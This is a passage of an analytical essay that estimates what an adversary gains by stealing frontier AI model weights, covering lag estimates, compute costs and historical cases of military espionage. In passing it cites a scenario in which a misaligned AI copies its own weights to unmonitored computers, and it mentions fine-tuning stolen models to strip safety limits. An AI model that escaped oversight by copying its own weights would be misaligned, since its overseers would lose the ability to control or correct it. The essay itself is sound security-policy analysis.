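on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and a steep slope means that the benchmark separates models of similar ability well. Doing well on a hard test raises a model's rating more than doing well on an easy one. Epoch has also built a version of the index for cyber skills.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack by themselves on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

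The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber skills and mathematics. DeepSeek could not have trained on two of the benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a provisional ECI score for Kimi K3 the day after its announcement. He also measured it on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular average of about a dozen benchmarks.

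| Evaluator | Model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber (ECI) | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
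| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General (ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch's October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest further narrowing, but it comes from different tests. AISI gives less weight to its simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model that gets through one might fail against a real organisation.

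There is less evidence about Kimi K3's cyber abilities. CAISI based its preliminary score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American evaluation but remained well behind the leading American models. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the best closed American models, though it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at those tasks when it came out.

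### Looking back and looking forward

The lags in the table all measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. A state deciding whether to steal a model needs to know the forward lag, the time until it could match the leaders' present model by itself. The forward lag is also the better value for L in the months formula in the previous section.

The backward and forward lags would be equal if leader and follower improved at the same steady rate. If the leader gains a points a year on some index, the follower gains b, and g points separate them, then the leader was at the follower's current level 12g/a months ago (the backward lag), and the follower will reach the leader's current level in 12g/b months (the forward lag). Epoch found an average gap of 8 ECI points between open and closed models. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 18.1 points a year, excluding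 its Mythos Preview model, and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, an 8-point gap means a backward lag of 5.3 months and a forward lag of 7.0 months.

A sudden jump by the leader widens the difference between the backward and forward lags. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 converts its published score to about 161 on the ECI. K3 scored about 155.5, between two American models from February and March, so its backward lag would be the same if Mythos Preview had never existed. The forward lag does reflect the jump. If Moonshot and Zhipu continue on their own trends, Moonshot should match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its release and Zhipu about 8.8 months after, both in late December 2026. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group gives a lag of 11 months, until March 2027.

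These decimals overstate the method's precision. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from the dates of the two American models on either side of K3 and ignores the uncertainty in K3's score, which scaling01 puts between 153.9 and 158.2. In Epoch's table from May, American models reached the lower of those scores in December 2025 and the higher in April 2026, so K3 could have been anywhere from about three to seven months behind. The forward estimates also assume that trends continue and that the converted score for Mythos Preview is right. For Zhipu, scaling01 gives an interval of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

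Release dates also measure the lag imperfectly, because developers can have a working model before they release it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the official release. A thief who took it then would have been about ten months ahead of Moonshot's and Zhipu's projected dates. Chinese developers may also hold finished models back, in which case the estimates exaggerate their lag.

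### Why benchmark choice changes the answer

K3 trails by less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index and by about five months on the ECI. Rogin and Frankel used the first index in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* to show how close China had come. K3 scored 57, three points behind the best closed American model. But agent tasks (in which the model uses software by itself) and short coding problems make up 58% of that index's weight, and scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

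Moonshot's own selection of tests makes K3 look even better. It reported 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Agent and vision tests made up 24 of the 35. None covered cyber skills, biology or chemistry, and there was little serious mathematics. When Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

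Developers can also train towards well-known tests, deliberately or by copying models that do well on them. This may partly explain why CAISI, which included two tests that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, found a longer lag than the others, but it can't be the whole explanation. On AISI's simulated attacks, the same DeepSeek model did worse than an American model that was already seven months old and had never led the field in cyber skills. Long tasks seem to expose weaknesses that short ones don't, though AISI couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

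The right estimate depends on what the adversary wants the model for. A company that wants cheap coding help may be only weeks from an adequate Chinese substitute. An intelligence service that wants a model to break into networks unaided should expect to wait much longer, and the forward lag for that ability may exceed seven months. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

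### What waiting does to the price

A rival that starts later pays less, because better methods and data reduce the amount of computing needed for a given ability. If this amount falls by a factor of r each year and chip prices stay the same, a run that costs C today will cost C·r^(−t) after t years. For example, a hypothetical final run that costs $500 million today would cost $500 million/r after one year.

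| Computing needed falls by | Cost now | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | $500 million | $289 million | $167 million |
| 6 times a year | $500 million | $204 million | $83 million |

So a rival six months behind would save between $204 million and $289 million, less than the original $500 million, by stealing the finished model instead of doing the final run itself.

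The rate at which computing requirements fall is poorly known. It differs between abilities, and the follower's rate isn't necessarily the leader's. Calculating it from just two models can give a badly wrong answer. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it, with about an eleventh of the estimated training computing. Taken literally, this would mean that requirements fall more than 150-fold a year. More likely, OpenAI used more computing than it needed, Moonshot learned from other people's models, and the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, is off.

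The total must also include the cost of experiments. If the rival spends the same share of its computing on final runs as MiniMax or Zhipu did, the final run in this example implies a total cost of about $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, the data centre at Horinger could complete the final run in 52 to 74 days if it did nothing else, and the whole programme in roughly eight to twenty months. This calculation is crude, since Huawei's chips may be harder to use for training than their raw speed implies. But it suggests that a Chinese developer with one such site could carry out the final run of a frontier model much more easily than the research that makes the run worth doing.

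### What smaller states could build

A smaller state can pay for a respectable final training run. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that training Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 Nvidia H200s. At $2 per chip-hour that would be $12 million, though H200s normally cost more to rent than older chips. Buying the chips at $30,000 each, the price Interconnects gives for an H100, would cost at least $123 million.

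Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per weight per token. Epoch estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. A small rich country can therefore buy about as much computing for one final run as Moonshot used for a model that came close to GPT-5. It is less likely to have Moonshot's staff, data and years of experiments, and a public project that trains one model every year or two has few chances to build them up. By autumn 2026, the best models were also well ahead of GPT-5, and the leading developers' budgets had grown severalfold.

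Starting from somebody else's weights costs far less than training a model from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model with 70 billion weights to South-East Asian languages by training it on a further 200 billion tokens and then on millions of example instructions and answers. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. A smaller version, based on Google's Gemma, took 1,350 chip-hours, or about $2,700 at the same rate. SEA-LION could work this cheaply because Meta and Google had already paid for the original training and published the weights.

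## What does an adversary get from leaked or stolen weights?

Meta and Google published the weights that SEA-LION's team used, along with the information needed to run them. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the same kind of file without that information, and the developer is usually already working on the next model.

### What the weights contain

According to a report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has a model's weights needs only inference compute and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. At that price, $78 million would buy at least 15.6 trillion tokens.

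| What a thief might want | Do the weights supply it? |
|---|---|
| A working model | Yes, given chips and software to run it |
| The architecture | Mostly |
| Freedom to retrain the model | Yes |
| Use without the developer's monitoring | Yes |
| Training code | No |
| Training data | No, apart from passages the model has memorised |
| Experimental know-how | Very little |
| The next model | No |
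| Chips | No |

Kimi K3, whose details are public, shows how much of a model's design someone could work out from the weights alone. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The sizes of its weight arrays reveal that nearly every layer has 896 experts, but not that the model should use 16 of them for each token. That number is in a separate settings file, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* shows. A thief would have to steal that file too, or experiment until the model worked. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need and an engineer can memorise.

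The software needed to run a stolen model is a less obvious obstacle. K3's design is unusual enough that the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, had to rebuild part of how it stores earlier text. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that vLLM could run K3 on the day the weights came out, but Moonshot had contributed code and worked with vLLM's maintainers beforehand. Someone who stole a closed model would get no such help and would have to steal the developer's software or write a replacement. Engineers who build such models could probably do that fairly quickly, but a criminal gang might not be able to.

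The weights also reveal little about the research behind them. A thief who copied one of Ai2's finished models would learn nothing about the thousand or so others that the institute fine-tuned while developing a recipe. But if a company trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could ask the model about the company's methods, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he calls hastily written. A reader of the post doubted that current models contain this information. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too, which would give the thief much more than the table suggests.

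### The chips for one copy

Moonshot publishes most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, half a byte. The minimum number of chips with 80 gigabytes of memory therefore seems easy to calculate:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so 18 chips

The real files are larger. Hyperstack measured them at 1.56 terabytes in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), which would fill 20 chips. About half of the extra size comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. Most of the rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

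Twenty chips still aren't enough, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the usual way of splitting it across chips requires equal shares. The number of chips must divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token, so it can only be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sixteen chips of this size can't hold the weights, so Hyperstack used 32 Nvidia H100s.

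The model began answering eleven minutes after Hyperstack started it up. The company charged $64 an hour for the cluster at its cheapest rate, which lets it take the machines back at any time. A year at that rate would cost about $561,000, while buying 32 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $960,000, plus the machines and network around them. Newer chips have more memory, and vLLM's makers say K3 barely fits on eight of Nvidia's B300s. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 chips, which would run the model more efficiently, but one copy needs far fewer.

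Retraining a model takes more memory than running it. By a common rule of thumb, full retraining needs about 16 bytes per weight, since the chips must keep several extra numbers for each one. For K3 that comes to 44.8 terabytes, or 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model.

So a small state, or even a rich criminal group, could afford to run one copy of a model this size.

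### From one copy to 30,000 agents

One copy of a model can serve many users, but Hyperstack's copy of K3 accepted at most 49 requests at once, with room for 140,352 tokens of text between them. With all 49 running, each would get fewer than 2,900 tokens, which is enough for a chat but hardly enough for an agent working through a large program. If each agent needed 50,000 tokens, only two would fit. Hyperstack was demonstrating that older chips could run K3 at all, and it left some memory unused.

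Better hardware processes far more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip on agentic coding tasks, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. The total includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so a chip serves fewer than the roughly 120 users that dividing 6,083 by 50 would suggest.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose a thief wanted to run that many agents on a model that ran like K3, with each agent writing 50 tokens per second. The thief would need about 2,500 B300s if each agent read nine tokens for every one it wrote, and almost 25,000 if it read 99. These ratios are invented, Anthropic keeps the size of its models secret, and agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs. But the thief would still need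 hundreds or thousands of times as many chips as for a single copy.

A rival state could find enough machines to run the model at scale, though it would have to take them from other work. A weaker actor that can afford only one machine gets answers as good as the developer's, but far fewer of them. That is enough for a group that needs help with one difficult problem, but a group that wants to search every program in a country's power grid for flaws might need 30,000 agents.

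A thief short of chips could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could do this with stolen American models, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. The smaller model would be somewhat less capable than the original, but a thief who has the weights can generate as much training data as its chips allow, without a developer watching for suspicious queries.

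### Motives for theft

Banerjee thinks a thief would make little money by selling access to a stolen model, because established developers have more chips and can spread their costs over more customers. His example is Russia trying to undercut OpenAI. SemiAnalysis gives B300 rental prices of $2.26 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $3.00 at retail, so a thief paying retail prices would pay about a third more for chips than those companies.

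Selling the weights to another state might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts they are worth much when open models are only a couple of months behind. He assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them. A state with no model of its own could download a slightly older open one for free.

Misuse is a better reason to steal a model. A thief can fine-tune the model to remove its safety limits and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. People can do the same with an open model, so the theft helps only if the stolen model can do something useful that the open ones can't.

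Activists who believe that all models should be open might steal one to leak it publicly. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this, since it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. The developer could recognise its own model, for example by training it beforehand to react to a secret passphrase. He also considers a misaligned AI that copies its own weights to computers nobody monitors, which is a different problem from theft by a hostile state or group.

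### Why unreleased models are better targets

Banerjee thinks the best target is a model its developer hasn't released. Once customers can use a frontier model, a thief can pay for access or distil it, and open models will soon be about as good. If open models lag by as much as Epoch AI and AISI measured, stealing the newest released model would gain a rival state about four months at most for general purposes, though perhaps seven for attacks on networks.

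Banerjee also points out that developers would tighten security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance. A state that expects this should wait for a more valuable model. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many chances.

Nobody outside the company can query or distil an unreleased model, so an adversary has fewer alternatives to stealing it. The thief also gets the model earlier than customers do, by six weeks in the case of Mythos Preview. The Cipher Brief says companies build some models only for internal use, including to speed up AI research. These models have no release date, so the thief's advantage lasts until its own country or an open developer builds something as good.

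Banerjee's argument leaves out one reason to steal a model that is already on sale. A copy lets an adversary study a system that the other side relies on, in private and for as long as it likes. Building its own model doesn't give it this opportunity, so an adversary that already has a better model could still gain from the theft, even though the months formula would put the gain at zero. An open release offers the same opportunity for free if the other side uses the published version.

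### Could a stolen model speed up the thief's research?

A thief gains most from a model that helps it build its own next model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a theft. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2, an unreleased model, from a fictional American company in early 2027. Agent-2 has roughly tripled the speed at which the company improves its methods. China can now use Agent-2 too, but it stays behind because it has less computing power and the American company has a better model by the following month.

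The possible gain is larger than the lag alone implies. Suppose the thief would need L months to build an equivalent model itself. With the stolen model it does research at s times the pace of unaided humans, and with its own models at s₀ times. By the time it would have caught up anyway, the theft has given it an extra

(s − s₀) × L

months of research, measured at the unaided pace, which stays useful after the thief's own model arrives.

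The value of s depends on how much of the work a model can speed up. Imagine that it makes a share p of research five times faster, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, takes as long as before. Then

s = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/5)

The table uses this formula with L = 7 and assumes the thief's own models don't help (s₀ = 1). The values of p are invented.

| Share of research that speeds up | Overall pace | Extra research after seven months |
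|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.78 times | 12.4 months |
| 50% | 1.67 times | 4.7 months |
| 20% | 1.19 times | 1.3 months |

A rival state with good models of its own would gain less. If those models already made its research 1.4 times faster, the gain in the middle row would fall from 4.7 months to 1.9.

A thief with few chips will probably gain less from a model than the developer it robbed, because its researchers wait longer for experiments. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's total computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times the effective computing that DeepSeek had in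 total. Effective computing usually counts better methods as well as chips, so the gap in hardware alone may be smaller. Even so, a thief with DeepSeek's computing power could not have run a stolen copy of the intern on nearly the same scale.

Some evidence suggests that models already speed up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 combined hours, they closed 97% of the performance gap set by the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, which almost any thief could afford. But the experiment covered a single problem with a measurable result, and the company that ran it sells the agents.

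Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The benchmark gives the model the code and data behind each paper, which stolen weights don't include. Thieves could still use the model with their own code and data, so those who already had a good research programme would benefit most. A rival state is much more likely to have one than a terrorist group.

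Nobody outside the companies can say which row of the table is closest to reality. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) judges the evidence insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and notes that nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose.

### Two leaks and what followed

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first was LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Within days, volunteers had the smallest version running on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't recall those already downloaded. In July it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

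An adversary that took the leaked LLaMA weights in early March had them about four and a half months before Meta gave away a better model, Llama 2, in July. The leak could have saved the adversary more time than that if it encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2, which might otherwise have come out later. It could have saved less if another developer's open model would have met the adversary's needs before July.

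The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model online that approached GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral had made the older model by retraining Llama 2. By the end of April, both Meta and Mistral had published open models that were about as good or better, so the leak saved an adversary three months at most.

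We can't infer much from either case about what would follow a leak in 2026. Those models were much less useful to an attacker than today's, and open successors arrived quickly because their developers wanted to publish them. The leading American companies don't plan to publish their best models. A customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, and someone to whom Meta had given access probably leaked LLaMA, whereas a frontier company that keeps its weights in-house mainly has to worry about its own staff and intruders.

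### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known breaches involved other information. The Cipher Brief mentions two cases, both involving information closer to the know-how that weights lack. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how the company designs its systems, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged distillation rather than weight theft.

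RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier companies and government specialists, to judge how hard it would be to steal a model's weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, estimated which attack methods each could use, and described five corresponding levels of security. It concluded in 2024 that if AI advances quickly, adequate protection will take far more investment than companies were on course to make. Companies have since announced stronger measures, which outsiders can't easily check.

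RAND thinks weights are easier to guard than a company's ideas. Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights, so a company can let them use the model through systems that prevent copying. The files are also so large that moving them should be easier to notice. But size alone doesn't give a company much time to stop a transfer, since Hyperstack needed only about 32 minutes to download all of K3 to each of its four machines.

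The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. If a state uses a stolen model only inside its own laboratories, the developer can't try a secret passphrase on it. RAND also had to rely on experts' word for a few of the advanced methods on its list, because the evidence that states use them isn't public.

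## What did earlier thefts of military technology save?

There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model to study, so the nearest evidence comes from thefts of older military secrets. Historians have read documents and interviewed participants on the thief's side. They can say what the thief received, how much work remained, and occasionally what the thief would have built without the theft.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

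The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb without espionage, though more slowly. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he describes how Soviet physicists had made a good start before any spy helped them. In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should.

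The first important secret to reach Moscow, in October 1941, was a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible within two or three years. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed it on. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief, suspected that such good information was a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the bomb project, saw the report about a year later and judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

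Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, sent more valuable material from about the end of 1944. He warned that plutonium atoms sometimes split by themselves, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and didn't know this. Fuchs also described the design of the American plutonium bomb in detail. Kurchatov and Khariton were under pressure to work quickly, so they copied that design for the first Soviet bomb.

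Kurchatov had to hide the source of this information from most of his scientists. Many thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired his intuition. The scientists had to reproduce the stolen results, since nobody could cite a spy as evidence. Kurchatov learned from espionage which approaches would succeed, but his scientists still had to do much of the work.

### How much time did the spies save?

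Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years, according to a profile of him by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The profile quotes a letter in which Kurchatov wrote that espionage had made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, puts the saving at one to two years, citing unnamed historians. Many veterans of the Soviet bomb project believed until the last years of the Soviet Union that they had done everything themselves.

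American forecasts seem to imply a larger saving, but espionage was only one reason they were wrong. Weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, nearly four years too late. According to a later CIA study, the forecasters had failed to allow not only for espionage but also for German scientists, information that America had made public after the war, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, which Hiroshima had proved to everyone. Many Westerners also thought Soviet science was backward, according to The New York Review of Books, so some of the four-year error probably reflects their prejudice.

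### Uranium and factories

Stalin made the bomb his top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union already had much of the American design, but its first test was still four years away. The Americans, with no design to copy, had taken three years and nine months from Roosevelt's approval to their first test. The comparison is unfair to the Soviet scientists, whose country had just lost more than 26 million people and much of its industry, but it does show how much work remained after the Soviet Union had the plans.

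Much of that job was finding uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough, and it discovered large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. In 1945 Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That lucky find may therefore have saved about as much time as all the spies did by some estimates, though saving a year on the reactor need not have brought the bomb forward by a year.

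The factories caused delays too. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

Scientists can design a bomb while others produce its fissile material, and whichever job takes longer sets the date. Suppose the design takes D months without espionage and D′ months with it, and the material takes M months. Espionage then saves

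max(D, M) − max(D′, M) months

If M is 48 months, D is 60 and D′ is 12 (all invented figures), the spies take four years off the design work but bring the bomb forward by only one year. The spies also sent information about plutonium, so they probably shortened M a little.

### Copying a whole bomber

The Soviet Union had an even better starting point with the B-29, America's most advanced bomber of the war. Three landed in Siberia after missions against Japan, and the Soviet authorities kept them, so engineers could measure every part of a machine they knew worked.

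CBS News reports that thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked on the copy, called the Tu-4, 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. They took one aircraft apart, measured about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. According to Warfare History Network, they also had to produce unfamiliar alloys, convert the thickness of aluminium sheets from inches to metric, and redesign the gun system for Soviet cannon. The engines were a Soviet design. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* mentions severe problems at many of the factories involved. The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, almost two years after the order to build it.

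This case is unusual because we know what the alternative was. The designer Andrei Tupolev had planned a similar bomber, the 64, by August 1944. The Federation of American Scientists says the Soviet Union dropped it in June 1945 in favour of an exact copy of the B-29, the Tu-4. The gain was therefore the difference between the Tu-4 and the 64, which is much smaller than the difference between a B-29 and no bomber. Nobody can say when the 64 would have flown, or how well.

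More than 270 Tu-4s were in service by 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* also credits the project with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. That modernisation may have been worth more than the bombers. But the suppliers learned by having to make every part themselves, which someone who copies an AI model's files doesn't have to do.

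### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) that imitation of this kind has become much less rewarding. Their argument starts from the growing complexity of weapons, because more parts and finer tolerances create more ways for the whole machine to fail. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, had 1.7 million.

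They think complexity hurts imitators in two ways. First, an imitator needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers almost as good as the inventor's. Soviet spies obtained information about America's quiet submarine propellers, for example, but Soviet machine tools weren't precise enough to make them. Second, more of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. Even the United States lost the ability to make a material for its own nuclear warheads after the experienced staff left. Regaining that ability took ten years and more than $90 million.

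Gilli and Gilli test this with two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little experience building such ships, and its navy ignored intelligence about the new design, but Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. German steelmakers and chemical firms could apply what they already knew to armour and shells. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British and German guns were about equally accurate.

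China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it hired engineers who had worked for Western companies. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, but in early 2019 Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior to the F-22, with a shape that was easier to detect and underpowered engines. China had spent about $22 billion developing an engine between 2010 and 2015.

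They conclude that China saved little time or money. The J-20 took about 20 years, as did the F-22. They estimate that a J-20 costs 14 to 20% less than an F-22, but their figures of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 imply 16 to 30%.

The bigger problem is that the article compares China with the United States rather than with China without the stolen data. China had previously built only old Soviet designs, yet it took about as long as the United States to produce a somewhat worse aircraft. Without espionage it might have needed 30 years. The article shows that theft didn't bring China level with the United States, but not how much theft helped. The J-20 was also already flying before the last of the three thefts, which limits what we can learn from the hacking.

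### The replies

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts Gilli and Gilli's argument for the most advanced weapons but doubts their comparison of the *Dreadnought* with stealth. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he points out that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided munitions are a better modern equivalent, and China has mastered those more successfully. In his view, the spread of cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether countries choose to build them. He adds that Gilli and Gilli ignore export controls and say little about the arms trade, which may transfer more technology than spying does.

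Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that battleships were the most complex weapons of their day and had new turbines and fire-control systems. The F-22 also improved on existing technology. On radar, the older F-117 looked as big as a golf ball, and the F-22 as big as a marble. The comparison is therefore reasonable, but two cases are very few for a theory about 150 years of weapons.

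Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose work Gilli and Gilli had criticised, had an exchange with them in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). He had earlier warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Model weights fit that word better than the technologies he probably had in mind.

### Is a model more like a bomber or a blueprint?

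| Case | What the imitator obtained | What it still had to supply | Time to a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Design and research results | Uranium, reactors, factories | Four years from the crash programme's start |
| B-29 | Complete aircraft | Alloys, engines, every part | Almost two years |
| F-22 | Design data | Engines, software, test experience | About 20 years, for an inferior aircraft |
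| Model weights | The finished model | Chips and software to run it | Under an hour for Kimi K3, with software ready |

The last row gives the strongest objection to applying Gilli and Gilli's argument to AI. They quote the remark that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A developer's engineers may not be able to explain why their training recipe works, but the results are in the weights, and a copy works as well as the original. A thief can also test the copy immediately, while Beria had to wait until August 1949 to be sure his scientists' bomb would explode. Testing wouldn't reveal every hidden behaviour the developer had trained into the model, but it would show whether the model could do useful work.

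The comparison with uranium is closer, because a stolen model is useless without chips. In the formula above, stolen weights reduce D′ to almost zero, and M becomes the time needed to obtain enough chips. If a rival state needs seven months to build an equally good model and ten months to get the chips for 30,000 agents, the theft saves it no time at that scale. But one copy needs so few chips that the state could run it almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't make even one bomb until it had enough plutonium.

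Uranium also shows the risk of relying on scarcity. In December 1945 the head of the American bomb project claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in Germany. Advanced chips, unlike uranium ore, have to be manufactured, which requires the kind of specialised machinery and accumulated experience that Gilli and Gilli describe. Their argument may therefore be more useful for predicting whether China can replace American chips than whether it can use a stolen model.

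Gilli and Gilli expect countries to need investment in many disciplines, and much trial and error, before their armed forces can put AI models into weapons. A stolen model could guide a drone only after engineers had connected it to sensors and controls, tested it in bad conditions and trained people to use it. Writing malicious code or translating intercepted messages takes far less preparation, so a thief would probably benefit from those uses first.

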